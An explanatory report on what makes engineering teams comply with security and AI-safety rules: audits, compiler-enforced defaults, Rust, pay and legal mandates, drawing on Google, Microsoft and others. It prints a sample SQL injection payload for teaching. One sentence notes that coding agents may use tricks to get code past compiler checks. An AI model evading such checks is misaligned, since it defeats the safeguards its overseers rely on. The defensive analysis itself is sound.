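The case for audits is strongest for routine work that everyone supports but keeps postponing, such as access reviews. Every few months, a manager checks who can open the customer database and removes people who have left or changed jobs. The work is dull and rarely earns anyone a promotion. But if the company needs a SOC 2 report by June, the security team can insist on the review and the sales team will support it.

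In the earlier formula for when a team follows a rule, the audit raises p, the chance that somebody notices a skipped review. It can also raise L, the team's loss if that happens, because the failure may appear in a report that customers read. An honest auditor can also test an access review fairly well by checking whether people who have left still have active accounts and asking for an explanation of any that remain.

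The same argument applies to backups, encrypted laptops and second approvals for code changes. Engineers may find these controls annoying, but each can prevent harm, and a company with none of them would probably be safer after a serious audit. Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's SOC 2 working group, told the Journal of Accountancy that companies that care about security see an auditor's findings as a chance to improve. He is a partner at an accounting firm, so he is hardly neutral, but audits probably do help most when the company wants to know about its weaknesses.

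Audits help less when the problem is in the code. Schoenfeld notes that auditors are experts in evaluating controls and don't know more about the technology than the company's own managers. SOC audits don't guarantee that a company will avoid breaches, and customers usually can't hold the audit firm liable if one happens. An audit might lead a team to introduce code review, but it probably won't make the reviewers better at finding flaws.

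Preparing for an audit also takes time that engineers could spend on security. At DeepDelver's company, each employee spent about two hours on individual tasks for the audit. This included half an hour securing a laptop and taking screenshots to prove it, which at least had a clear benefit, and another half-hour on a written performance evaluation. At a company with 200 employees, this would total 400 hours, or about ten working weeks for one person.

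Bad audits can weaken the incentive to pay for good ones. If customers can't tell a thorough report from a template, a careful company gets little commercial reward for a more expensive examination, and its competitors can undercut it. The Journal of Accountancy advises companies to ask how the auditor will choose samples, check the firm's peer review results, and be suspicious of offers that seem unrealistically fast or cheap. Customers could ask similar questions when they receive a report, though that takes more effort than checking that one exists.

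### What SOC 2 and ISO 42001 test about AI

A SOC 2 examination can cover an AI product much as it covers any other software. An auditor might test who can read users' conversations with a chatbot, who can replace the model behind it, and whether someone approves changes before release. These checks are useful because a chatbot that shows one customer's documents to another has a serious security problem.

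But none of SOC 2's five subjects specifically covers bias, dangerous advice or other harmful output. A company could add its own control, such as requiring a signed test report for every new version. The auditor would then check a sample of releases for those reports. The team in the first example, which used English prompts to test a product it sold mostly in Brazil, would pass if it had the signed reports.

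ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to manage its AI. The organisation has to assess risks, consider how its systems could affect people and society, choose suitable controls, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. It can then hire an outside body to check whether it meets the standard and, if it does, issue a certificate. As with SOC 2, the organisation decides which of its activities the certificate covers.

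ISO 42001 is more likely than SOC 2 to expose the problem with the Brazilian product, because it requires someone to consider who uses the system and how it might harm them. A thoughtful person would notice that most users write in Portuguese. But the standard doesn't set a maximum rate of harmful answers, and certification doesn't require the outside body to test the chatbot by attacking it. Two companies could hold the same certificate even if one company's chatbot gives dangerous advice far more often than the other's. The outside review of Anthropic's safety framework has a similar limit because it covers only procedure.

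Auditors couldn't solve this by trying a few prompts. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in one out of every 10,000 conversations, an auditor who tried 25 random conversations would have about a 0.25 per cent chance of seeing a dangerous answer. A 95 per cent chance would take about 30,000 conversations. Someone who wants a dangerous answer also won't choose prompts at random, and will keep trying until something works.

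Red teams search for failures in the same deliberate way, so their work usually tests a chatbot better than a random sample does. An auditor could check whether the red team was independent of the product team, what it found, and whether the product team fixed the problems before launch. The auditor could also have someone repeat a few of the successful attacks on the released product, much as the researchers in Gujarat had people repeat the pollution measurements. Neither SOC 2 nor ISO 42001 requires this, but a company could ask for it when it hires an auditor.

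## Do platform defaults work better than rules?

For some kinds of security flaw, protections built into shared tools work far better than written rules. Google has built several security rules into the tools its developers use, so code that breaks one never becomes a working program. Two very common kinds of flaw have nearly disappeared from the products it builds this way. However, most of the evidence comes from Google, and the method works only for rules that a machine can check. Defaults that a team can switch off on its own have worked less consistently.

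### How Google stops developers from writing a flaw

Many databases take commands in a language called SQL. Suppose a shop's website lets customers look up their orders by name, and the developer's code builds the command by joining three pieces of text:

`"SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + name + "'"`

When Ana types her name, the database returns Ana's orders. But an attacker can type `' OR 'a'='a` into the name box, and the database then receives this command:

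`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '' OR 'a'='a'`

Because "a" always equals "a", the database returns everyone's orders. Security engineers call this SQL injection.

A secure-coding standard would require developers to keep users' text out of database commands and pass it to the database separately. This is a good rule, but a large program may build commands in hundreds of places. The text may also pass through several other parts of the program first, so the developer can't easily tell where it came from.

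Google changed the functions that send the commands. Programming languages sort values into types, such as numbers and text, and a compiler (the program that turns source code into software a computer can run) can reject code that supplies the wrong type. *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* explains that the functions Google's developers use to query its Spanner database accept only a special type called TrustedSqlString, not ordinary text. Developers can create a TrustedSqlString only through a few approved functions, which accept only text that a programmer wrote into the program itself or that comes from another trusted source, such as a configuration file.

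The shop's developer would therefore have to write `SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = @name` and supply the name separately. The database then treats whatever the customer typed as a name to look up, and the attacker's text matches nobody. If the developer tries the old way, the program doesn't compile. This works even if the developer has never read the standard or heard of SQL injection.

"Untrusted text never becomes part of a command" is an invariant, meaning a property that a system must always have and that a machine can check. The compiler only has to check the type at the point of use, which avoids the slow and unreliable work of tracing each piece of text through the whole program. A security expert can then study the few functions that create a TrustedSqlString instead of reading a million lines of code that use the type.

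Google applies the same idea to cross-site scripting, in which an attacker uses a website to run code in someone else's browser. For example, a search page might display search terms that it takes from the link. An attacker can hide code in the link and persuade somebody to click it. If the page doesn't treat the terms as plain text, the browser runs the code as if it were part of the website, and the code can read the victim's private data on that site.

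*If It's Not Secure, It Should Not Compile* (Wang, Bangert and Kern, 2021) describes how Google prevents this in JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages. The security team read the technical specifications for web pages and listed the functions and properties that can cause a browser to run text as code. The compiler rejects every use of these, without checking whether it is dangerous. Developers have to use safe replacements, which accept only six special types.

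A developer can create a value of these types in four ways. The first three are to write the text into the program, run it through a filter that removes anything the browser might execute, or insert it into a template that handles each piece safely. If none of these works, the fourth is to call a function that declares any text safe. The compiler bans that function too, unless a security expert has reviewed the code and added the file to a central list of exceptions. The reviewer first checks that the safe functions can't do the job, then whether the code is clear enough to be confident that it is secure.

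Much of the method is making the rule easy to follow. When the compiler rejects a line, it shows a corrected version where possible and lists where to ask for help. The developer gets this message almost immediately, while still working on the code, as in the experiment by Gorski and others.

### What happened to cross-site scripting at Google

Google made the checks compulsory for all its JavaScript in early 2018, which affected tens of thousands of engineers. Wang and colleagues give figures for one product, a busy web application with a few tens of interface engineers. It had ten reported flaws of this kind in the year before the team adopted the method, two during the year of adoption and one in the year after.

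If the underlying rate had stayed the same, a split at least as uneven as ten and one would occur about 1 per cent of the time. The rate probably changed, but the compiler may not have been the only cause. The team was one of the first to follow the new practices strictly, so it may have cared more about security than most. It also spent about a year cleaning up its old code, which would have removed some flaws even without a check on new code.

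Across the company, these flaws made up a steadily smaller share of the serious vulnerabilities that outsiders reported to Google over more than two years. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that other security measures may have contributed to the decline. But a growing share of the remaining flaws came from old code exempt from the checks, even though the amount of exempt code was shrinking. Safer browsers or better training should have helped old and new code alike, so this pattern is good evidence that the checks themselves prevented flaws.

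*Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* covers a longer period. Around 2014, Google typically found tens of cross-site scripting flaws a year in each large application, such as Gmail. By 2024, the yearly total across all applications built on its protected web frameworks was in the low single digits. Some large services, including the web version of Google Photos, had never had such a flaw reported. SQL injection was practically absent from the company's internal code.

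Kern doesn't publish yearly counts or the number of applications, so outsiders can't calculate the exact reduction. But if just ten large applications once had 20 flaws each, the fall from 200 to fewer than five would be a reduction of more than 97 per cent, and the true starting figure may well have been higher.

Google is reporting on its own work here, and Kern helped develop the method. Over the same decade, Google also added other protections, including checks inside the browser. Still, these numbers are harder to skew in the company's favor than most self-reported ones. Google has paid outsiders millions of dollars for reporting cross-site scripting flaws, so many skilled people have a reason to find any that its own engineers miss.

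### How often developers needed an exception

A strict default is useless if every team needs an exception. Between October 2018 and February 2019, soon after the large-scale rollout, developers submitted roughly 10,000 changes a week that involved JavaScript, and the security team received fewer than eight requests for review a week. Later, the share of JavaScript changes that needed a security review stayed below 0.1 per cent. After a company-wide clean-up campaign, developers asked about one question a week on the internal help forum.

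The small number of exceptions keeps the central team small. Google's *High-Confidence, Scalable Secure Development*, a statement to the US standards agency NIST, reports that the continuing work takes about a dozen full-time security engineers, who maintain the tools and review exceptions for more than ten thousand developers, or over 800 developers per engineer. The responsible AI staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed had to win over teams one by one, which no one could do for 800 developers.

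Shared tools also reach teams that a rule would miss, such as those in the earlier example whose 38 features never entered the testing process. A compiler check applies to a team that joined the company last week and to code that an AI agent wrote without reading the rules file.

### Safer languages in Android

Memory flaws, such as the use of freed memory in the earlier C++ example, need a different tool. The compiler for the programming language Rust tracks which part of a program owns each block of memory. If the developer who fixed the memory leak had been working in ordinary Rust, the compiler would have enforced the rule against accessing freed memory by rejecting any code that broke it. Developers can still write potentially unsafe operations, but they have to put them in a block marked "unsafe", which reviewers can find easily.

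Google's Android team began moving new development to Rust and other memory-safe languages around 2019. According to Google (2024), memory flaws fell from 76 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 per cent in 2024. Their number also fell, from 223 to fewer than 50 (The Hacker News, 2025), so a rise in other flaws cannot fully explain the smaller share. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share dropped below 20 per cent for the first time in 2025.

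This is surprising at first, because most of Android's code was still in unsafe languages in 2024. Google explains it by the age of the code. People gradually find and fix the flaws in a piece of code, so if nobody adds new ones, the number left after t years is roughly

N(t) = N(0) × e^(−t/λ)

where N(0) is the number at the start and λ is the average time a flaw survives. In Android and the Chromium browser, λ is about 2.5 years. Five-year-old code then has e^2, or about 7.4, times fewer flaws per line than new code. Figures from a study of open-source software give a smaller ratio of 3.4. In both cases, new code is where most of the flaws are, so a company can remove most of the problem without rewriting its old programs.

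The formula describes flaws that people eventually found. Old code may contain others that nobody has looked for in the right way, and a better search method could reveal many at once. Google was also making its older C and C++ code safer during this period, and it says this may have contributed to the fall.

The difference between languages is even larger. Vander Stoep counts one potential memory flaw in about 5 million lines of Android's Rust code, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical rate of about 1,000 per million for C and C++. One flaw is too few for a precise estimate, and people have had much longer to find flaws in the C and C++ code. But even if Android's Rust code contained five flaws, its rate would be a thousand times lower.

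That single flaw was in a program that decodes images, and Google caught it before release. It arose in unsafe Rust, which makes up about 4 per cent of the Rust code. Android's standard memory manager would also have stopped attackers from exploiting it. Some phone makers can still replace that memory manager, and Google is trying to persuade them to make it mandatory.

Developers also seem to lose little time by using Rust. Among medium and large changes, the team had to undo Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes, and Rust changes spent about 25 per cent less time in review. Google didn't assign projects to languages at random, so some of the difference may come from the kind of work people choose to do in Rust. But many developers write both languages, so differences in programming skill are less likely to explain the whole gap. In terms of the earlier formula for when a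 team complies, using Rust may save a team more effort than it takes.

Searching for flaws afterwards has worked less well. *Secure by Design* (Rebert and Kern, 2024) describes a serious flaw in the software for reading WebP images. Google had tested the code heavily by fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see what breaks. The tests ran 97.55 per cent of the code in the relevant file and still missed the flaw. Fuzzing can also find more bugs than people can fix. One fuzzing tool has found over 5,000 bugs in Linux, and hundreds are unfixed at any time.

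### Defaults that customers can switch off

A company that sells tools usually can't force its customers to use them safely, but it can change the default settings. Amazon did this in April 2023 for the storage "buckets" where its cloud customers keep files. New buckets now block public access unless the customer turns the block off, so one mistaken permission is less likely to expose a customer's files to the internet. Amazon left existing buckets as they were.

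GitHub, a website where developers store and share code, made a similar change in 2024 to stop people from accidentally publishing passwords and access keys. If GitHub recognises one in an upload to a public project, it blocks the upload by default. The developer can remove the password or key, or give a reason and continue. Both changes protect people who never read security advice, but the customer still makes the final decision.

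Customers may often opt out of defaults. *Coding Practices and Recommendations of Spring Security for Enterprise Applications* (Islam, Rahaman and colleagues, 2020) examined 28 applications that use Spring Security, a popular set of security tools for Java programs. By default, Spring Security protects against forged requests, in which a malicious website makes a visitor's browser send a command, such as an order to transfer money, to another site where the visitor is logged in. Developers had switched this protection off in 17 of the 28 applications, including six of the eight that were real products rather than demonstrations.

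The researchers suggest that developers switch the protection off to get rid of an error. The protection relies on a secret value that code running in the user's browser can't read under the default settings. Several popular tools for building web pages need to read that value, so the developer sees an error. Changing one setting would fix the problem and keep the protection, but switching the protection off also takes one line and removes the error.

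Not all 17 cases are security holes, since some applications identify their users in a way that makes forged requests harmless. The sample is also small and consists of popular public projects, so the rate elsewhere could be quite different. But Google's developers must have met similar frustrations, and they needed an expert's approval to get around the check, while developers using Spring could do it alone.

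Their choice is understandable given what customers ask for. *An Exploratory Study on the Engineering of Security Features* (Hermann, Peldszus and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 26 industry professionals, 22 of whom agreed that security features matter but come second to making the product work. Many developers also struggled to configure security libraries safely. This is a strong reason to choose good settings for them, but it also means they will probably remove a setting that breaks the page.

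### When the default is unsafe

Defaults can spread mistakes as widely as protections. Islam and colleagues found four defaults in Spring Security that they considered insecure. One was the strength setting for bcrypt, the password tool from the earlier experiments. The default was 10, and they recommended at least 16. Each step doubles the work of checking a password, so a setting of 16 would make both an attacker's guesses and the password check at every login 64 times slower. A company might reasonably choose something in between.

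Spring's default for the cookie that keeps a user logged in between visits is harder to defend, because it used MD5, the outdated function that some freelancers chose for passwords. A developer who followed the instructions and changed nothing would get the weak function. After the researchers reported their findings, Spring's maintainers updated the documentation on one point and considered the other issues for later versions, so today's defaults may be better.

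The idea that systems should be safe unless someone decides otherwise dates to at least 1975, when Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder proposed that a computer should refuse access by default and grant it only under specified conditions. In *SoK* (2024), Ruohonen reviewed 148 papers on safe defaults and found that designers have often ignored or misapplied the principle, especially in internet-connected devices such as cameras and home appliances. In 2016, researchers discovered Mirai, a network of such devices that attackers had taken over.

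A central team's choice of default therefore deserves much more scrutiny than an ordinary decision by one product team. A weak setting picked by one of 200 teams causes a problem in one product, but a weak default on the shared platform can cause it in up to 200, and each team has some reason to assume that the experts have already checked the setting.

### Why a compiler is stronger than a nudge

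Behavioural scientists have studied a gentler kind of default, in which one option is preselected but people can easily choose another. This is a nudge, a change in how a choice is presented that doesn't restrict it. Employers use one when they automatically enrol new staff in a pension plan.

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people. On average, people were about 27 percentage points more likely to end up with an option when it was the default than when they had to ask for it. The effect was large but varied widely. Forty-six results showed a clear positive effect, ten showed no clear effect, and in two the default backfired. Defaults worked better when people saw them as a recommendation or as the status quo.

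The average may be too high because of publication bias, the tendency of journals and researchers to publish striking results and leave out disappointing ones. Jachimowicz and colleagues tested for this and found that, if anything, studies with larger effects were missing. They also warned that such tests can mislead when results vary as much as these did. Later researchers found signs of substantial publication bias across nudge studies as a whole. Because those studies cover many techniques besides defaults, they don't prove that defaults are weak, but they are a good reason not to expect a new default to produce a 27-point effect.

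*The Limits of Defaults* (2021) describes an earlier study in which 82 per cent of people chose to donate when donating was the default, 42 per cent when not donating was the default, and 79 per cent when they had to choose without a default. Most of the gap between the two defaults therefore came from the default against donating, and asking everyone to decide worked nearly as well as making donation the default. The paper also notes that more recent research has found smaller and less consistent effects.

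*The Limits of Defaults* found, across four experiments and a combined analysis that added four pilot studies, that defaults had more influence when people had to decide quickly. When people had more time, the default's advantage was trivial or absent. A developer with a broken page has time to find the setting responsible, which may partly explain why so many Spring applications had the protection switched off.

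Google's compiler checks don't depend on haste or inattention. The main difference is who can opt out:

| Default | What happens if nobody intervenes | Who can opt out |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic pension enrolment | The employee joins the plan | The employee |
| Spring's protection against forged requests | The application has the protection | A developer on the project |
| GitHub's block on leaked keys | The upload stops | The developer who is uploading |
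| Google's compiler checks | The unsafe code does not compile | A security reviewer |

A developer who wants an exception to Google's checks must convince someone who doesn't share the product team's deadline. The exception then goes on a central list, so the company knows which files the rule doesn't cover. None of the studies of AI mandates had a record like that. The compiler would still reject the unsafe database command even if nudges had no effect on average.

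This is arguably no longer a default in the everyday sense, because Google still has a rule and enforces it with a gate when code compiles. The improvement over an ordinary rule comes from three changes made together: a machine does the checking, a safe alternative is ready to use, and someone outside the team approves exceptions. We can't tell from Google's figures how much each change contributed. Without the safe alternative, the gate would probably have led to thousands of requests for exceptions, and perhaps a revolt.

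### Old code, separate tools and judgement

When Google adds a new check, it automatically exempts existing code that would fail, since otherwise thousands of developers would have to stop work and rewrite it. By the end of 2020, less than 1 per cent of its more than one million JavaScript files were exempt from at least one check, though that could still mean thousands of files. Some teams rewrote their old code, while others waited for it to disappear as products changed. Waiting is sensible for a web page that will last two years, but it is a poor choice for a payment system that could stay exempt for twenty.

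The same problem is larger for memory flaws. Rebert and Kern say that Google has hundreds of millions of lines of C++ in active use and that rewriting them all will probably remain impractical. The company therefore expects to keep a lot of unsafe code for a long time and still needs testing and other protections for it.

The method also depends on shared tools. Wang and colleagues list four conditions, all present at Google, that make it easier to adopt: compulsory code review, one central store of code that reviewers can open, a way to require specific people's approval for specific files, and a single system for compiling everything. In a company where each of 200 teams compiles its code differently, the central team would have to persuade each one to install the check, and the usual problems of uneven adoption would return. LVMH's business units would face this difficulty.

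Google has released versions of its JavaScript checks and safe functions for anyone to use, so smaller companies don't have to build everything themselves, though they still have to pay for the move. *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (Rahman, Acar and colleagues, 2025) describes an industry meeting where 12 practitioners from nine companies regarded well-designed frameworks as critical for removing whole classes of flaws. It adds that moving to safer languages can take a lot of work and be hard to sell to senior leaders. The participants also preferred fixing problems automatically to sending developers more notifications, although one worried that people would stop learning about the risks.

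A determined developer can still get around the checks. JavaScript's type system has gaps, and Wang and colleagues show how two lines of odd-looking code can get a dangerous link past the compiler. They consider deliberate evasion a negligible problem at Google because another developer reviews every change and would notice. Evasion may be a bigger problem with coding agents, which can produce far more code than people can read carefully and may try tricks to get a program to compile. Google's published results come from a period when people wrote nearly all the code.

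The most important limit is that someone must state the rule precisely enough for a machine to check it. TrustedSqlString guarantees that a customer's text can't alter a database command. But a developer could write a valid command that fetches every order in the shop and shows the results to whoever asks. The compiler would accept it, because the types don't specify which customers should see which orders. Google can build some of these decisions into its frameworks, for instance by requiring every request to go through a permission check, but someone still has to decide who gets permission. This problem is harder for a default filter on an AI model, since even experts may disagree about whether a particular answer is harmful.

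## Do penalties, pay, named responsibility and law make teams comply?

A compiler can't check most decisions about safety, so companies also try to change what happens to people who ignore a rule. They can tie pay to security or make a named person answer for it, and governments can add fines. These measures can get a company to do a lot of work and adopt safeguards that are easy to count, but there is much less evidence that they reduce harm. Microsoft has tried most of them since 2002, and its record shows that a determined company can change a lot but that the effort can fade.

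### Microsoft makes security compulsory

In January 2002, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates told all employees by email that when faced with a choice between adding features and fixing security problems, "we need to choose security". Over the following months, whole product groups took security training and then searched their software for flaws. Lipner and Howard (2005), who worked in Microsoft's security unit, describe in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* how these "security pushes" disrupted schedules. They thought the pushes would have been much harder without active support from top management.

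In July 2004, Microsoft turned the pushes into a permanent process, the Security Development Lifecycle, according to its *A Decade of SDL*. The process became compulsory for any software likely to handle personal information, run in an organisation or connect to a network. It exempted little besides stand-alone programs such as games for very young children, which left few teams with reason to wonder whether the rule covered them.

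At the planning stage, each product team asked the central security team for an adviser, called a "security buddy" at Microsoft. The adviser stayed with the team until release and told its managers whether the security work was on track. Every team covered by Microsoft's rule was supposed to have an adviser, whereas the responsible AI staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed often worked only with teams that welcomed them.

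The central team carried out a Final Security Review two to six months before the software was finished. Reviewers rechecked bugs that the product team had first logged as security problems and later reclassified as harmless. This was sensible because relabelling a bug is much quicker than fixing it. If the reviewers found a pattern of flaws, the product team was supposed to return to the stage that had produced them, rather than only patch the flaws on the list.

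The early results were encouraging. Microsoft issued fewer serious security bulletins (public notices of flaws) for Windows Server 2003 in the year after release than it had for Windows 2000. Its web server needed only one bulletin in two years, for a component that was off by default. Some of the improvement probably came from such defaults, since the final review had changed which features were on by default.

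The before-and-after comparison for Microsoft's database, SQL Server 2000, is weaker. It sets the two years before Microsoft released the results of the security push against the two years after. If flaws in SQL Server lasted as long on average as those in Android, the second period would have had about 55 per cent fewer flaws even without the push, because the program was older. Lipner and Howard thought it was too early to draw firm conclusions.

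Eight years after the launch, Lipner said the process had made a significant difference. He cited fuzzing tests by an outside researcher, Dan Kaminsky, who found significantly fewer vulnerabilities. Kaminsky's tests are better evidence than Lipner's opinion, because Lipner helped to run the programme. The results suggest that compulsory reviews, with expert help and support from senior management, made Microsoft's software safer, though they can't show by how much or which part of the process mattered most.

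### The key that Microsoft didn't replace

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government broke into the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. They had obtained a signing key that Microsoft's systems used to issue digital passes to logged-in users. With it, they could make their own passes.

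The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a US government investigation, concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that the company's security culture was "inadequate".

Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. But staff replaced such keys by hand, and Microsoft stopped replacing them in 2021 after a large cloud outage. It had not finished building a system to replace keys automatically, and it had no alert to warn staff that a key was too old. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but a separate error let it open business and government accounts too.

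The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. It had written its own alert using detailed logs that Microsoft sold only in a premium package. Nine months later, Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers had obtained the key.

The decision to stop replacing keys illustrates the measurement problem described earlier. Everyone notices an outage within minutes and somebody has to explain it, whereas an old key causes no trouble until someone steals it. The Cyber Safety Review Board criticised Microsoft for decisions that gave security risks too little priority, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

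Microsoft's compulsory 2004 process might not have helped with the old key, because it was built around releasing new software, and replacing keys is part of running a service. The error that let a consumer key give access to government accounts is harder to excuse. The process required threat modelling, in which a team works out how an attacker could misuse each component, and that should find this kind of flaw.

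The investigators quoted Gates's email and concluded that Microsoft had drifted away from it. They judged the company's culture from its decisions, and did so after a disaster, when missed chances are easy to see. They also accepted that any one of the failures might have been understandable on its own.

However, hindsight doesn't explain the whole verdict, because other large cloud companies had protections that Microsoft lacked. They introduced several of these after attacks on login systems in 2009. Google, for example, replaced keys automatically where it could, and recorded most passes in a database when it issued them so that it could recognise a forgery.

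The investigators wanted Microsoft's chief executive and directors to take charge of security themselves, publish a plan with dates, and hold senior leaders accountable for it. They also suggested that Microsoft consider giving new features a lower priority until security had improved substantially. This was close to what Gates had asked for 22 years earlier.

### Security in pay and performance reviews

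Microsoft announced its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023, before the investigation ended. In April 2025, Microsoft's *Securing our future* reported that every employee had a "Security Core Priority" linked to performance reviews. Microsoft also appointed deputy chief information security officers, who answer for security in their parts of the company, and set up a central register of risks.

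Microsoft estimates that it put the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers on the work for 11 months, according to Campus Technology's *Microsoft Announces Security Advancements* (2025).

The pay of the chief executive, Satya Nadella, changed less. Microsoft's *2025 Proxy Statement* (2025), a document for shareholders, describes how the company made security a separate part of his annual cash bonus in the 2025 financial year. The amounts below are calculated from the statement's figures for his pay if he exactly met every target.

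| Part of Nadella's target pay, 2025 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Salary | $2.5 million |
| Bonus for revenue and operating income | $5.25 million |
| Bonus for products, customers and stakeholders | $0.75 million |
| Bonus for culture | $0.75 million |
| Bonus for security | $0.75 million |
| Shares, depending on revenue growth and share performance | $50 million |

Security therefore accounted for 1.25 per cent of Nadella's target pay. Growth in revenue from Xbox content and services determined 15 per cent of the share award, or $7.5 million, ten times the amount tied to security. If he had to choose between a security project and faster growth, his pay gave him very little reason to choose security.

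The directors gave him 140 out of 200 points for security, which was worth $1.05 million. Their reasons included the size of the initiative, progress in all six of its areas, a new security programme for European governments, and help for more than 700 rural hospitals. Most of these are activities, though they may all be worthwhile. The directors did not cite a fall in successful attacks on Microsoft or its customers.

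Nadella's total pay fell by about 6 per cent, to $90.6 million, in the 2026 financial year. A 5 per cent fall in Xbox content revenue helped reduce his cash bonus (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft says Stripe's Collison brings 'deep expertise in technology'*).

Even a small bonus can have some effect, because directors must discuss security every year and the chief executive probably cares about a bad score for non-financial reasons. A line in a performance review could matter more to an ordinary engineering manager than 1 per cent of pay does to Nadella, but that depends on how heavily the manager's boss weighs it against shipping on time. An employee may also meet the security priority by writing a paragraph about a training course, which would be performative compliance.

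### What Microsoft's progress figures count

Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026), published in July, gives the latest figures for the initiative. They measure different things.

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| More than 99% of full-time employees completed compulsory conduct training | Effort |
| More than 550,000 serious flaws in open-source software fixed | Effort |
| 1.4 million unused apps removed | Effort |
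| 99.97% of user and device pairs have sign-in that resists phishing | Coverage |
| Credential isolation between parts of the company reached 98.7% | Coverage |
| Defaults stop 83% of software pipelines from reaching unapproved package sources | Coverage |

The coverage figures are much more useful than the effort figures because they also show what is missing. About one in six pipelines, the automated systems that build and release software, could still reach unapproved sources of outside code. By contrast, nobody can tell whether the 550,000 fixed flaws are nearly all of them or a small share without knowing how many remain and how fast new ones appear.

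Some of the progress is impressive. Microsoft reported 99.6 per cent phishing-resistant sign-in in a November 2025 update, also called *Securing our future*. If the two figures count the same thing, the unprotected share fell from 0.4 per cent to 0.03 per cent in eight months. A team can't achieve that by filing a report, because it depends on whether the login system requires the stronger sign-in.

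But even very high coverage may not be enough, since attackers look for whatever is left unprotected. In 2023, they needed one old key. At 99.97 per cent coverage, a company with a million user and device pairs would still have 300 unprotected ones, and how much that matters depends on what those 300 can access.

Microsoft also measures engineers' attitudes to security. Its *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025) gives a nine-point improvement since February 2024. This may reflect a real change in culture, but engineers whose performance reviews include security have a reason to answer favorably.

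Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three of the programme's objectives as having reached their target, three as nearly complete and twelve as having made significant progress. The programme had 28 objectives in April 2025, so unless Microsoft has merged or dropped some, ten are in none of these groups.

None of these headline figures measures an outcome, such as successful break-ins, harm to customers or how long intruders go unnoticed. Outcome figures would be hard to interpret, because serious break-ins are rare and a company can only count the ones it knows about. In early June 2023, Microsoft would not have counted this intrusion because it had not yet discovered it. From the headline figures, outsiders can see that Microsoft has done a great deal of work and widely adopted several good safeguards, but not how much safer its customers have become.

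It is also unclear which measure produced the change. Microsoft introduced performance reviews, bonuses, deputy security chiefs, new defaults and an enormous amount of engineering work at about the same time. The engineering work and new defaults could explain all of the improvement in sign-in, without any effect from pay.

### Training, evaluation or someone responsible

Better evidence on which internal measures work comes from the efforts of many American companies to bring more women and Black people into management. Some programmes trained managers to recognise bias. Others included diversity in managers' performance evaluations, or made a particular person or committee responsible for results. Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly compared these approaches in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006).

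Research on corporate diversity programs measured who held management jobs, an outcome measure that the studies of AI mandates lack. Training and evaluation did the least to increase diversity, while companies that made someone responsible for it saw the broadest gains. Training and evaluation also worked better in those companies, perhaps because the person responsible noticed when training changed nothing.

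If the same is true of security, Microsoft's deputy security chiefs may matter more than the security line in everyone's performance review. Employees can easily leave a shared priority to each other, while a deputy can chase a team that has missed a deadline.

The companies chose their own programmes, though, so those that appointed someone may have been more determined to change in the first place. Success is also harder to show in AI safety, because the person responsible has to show that a harm didn't happen, rather than count the women in management. And responsibility without power may achieve very little. The applied scientist who was told that her findings didn't matter had a clear job, but the product team could ignore her.

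### Laws that companies can satisfy on paper

Outside pressure might give such people more power. Whether it does depends partly on how regulators and courts decide that a company has complied.

In *Working Law* (2016), the sociologist Lauren Edelman argued that American laws against employment discrimination were vague about what employers had to do, so companies created policies, offices and complaint procedures to show that they were acting fairly. Judges gradually accepted these as evidence of fairness, often without asking whether they worked. Edelman called this symbolic compliance. Her account goes further than Meyer and Rowan's by adding that these measures end up changing what the law means in practice.

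Ari Waldman's *Industry Unbound* (2021) describes a similar pattern in how technology companies handled privacy. Lawyers and compliance staff turned privacy law into forms, assessments and sign-offs. The companies could document a lot of activity, but their engineers kept designing products that collected as much data as before.

Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan were more optimistic in *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), for which they interviewed heads of privacy at large companies in several countries. American privacy law was fragmented and often vague, yet some American companies had strong privacy teams with access to senior leaders and a say in product design. Bamberger and Mulligan thought the vagueness had helped. Privacy officers couldn't comply just by completing a checklist, and nobody knew exactly what the regulator would object to next, so executives needed someone who could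 judge what customers would consider unacceptable.

These accounts seem to contradict each other, since vague laws lead to empty paperwork in two of them and to stronger teams in the third. The difference probably depends partly on who checks compliance. If a court accepts a written policy as proof of compliance, writing one is the easiest response to a vague law. A policy protects a company much less when an active regulator may inspect the product itself and punish the company for what it finds.

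The researchers also observed different parts of companies. A chief privacy officer may influence the chief executive while an engineer three levels down sees only another form to fill out. Settling the question would require following particular products to see whether the privacy team's influence changed them.

### New York's law on hiring algorithms

A law can also fail because companies decide for themselves whether it covers them. In New York City, employers that use certain automated tools to choose among job applicants must have the tools independently audited for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tools. Enforcement began in July 2023.

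In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues found that very few of the employers they examined had posted an audit or a notice. The others may not have broken the law, because it applies only if a tool plays a large enough part in the decision, and the employer judges whether it does. An employer might say that its software only suggests candidates and that a recruiter decides. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer broke the law or the law didn't apply. The researchers called this situation "null compliance".

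The published audits were also hard to interpret because nearly all reported results that passed a common threshold for possible discrimination. The hiring tools may be that fair, but an employer with a bad result could stop using the tool, or reconsider whether the law applied to it, and publish nothing.

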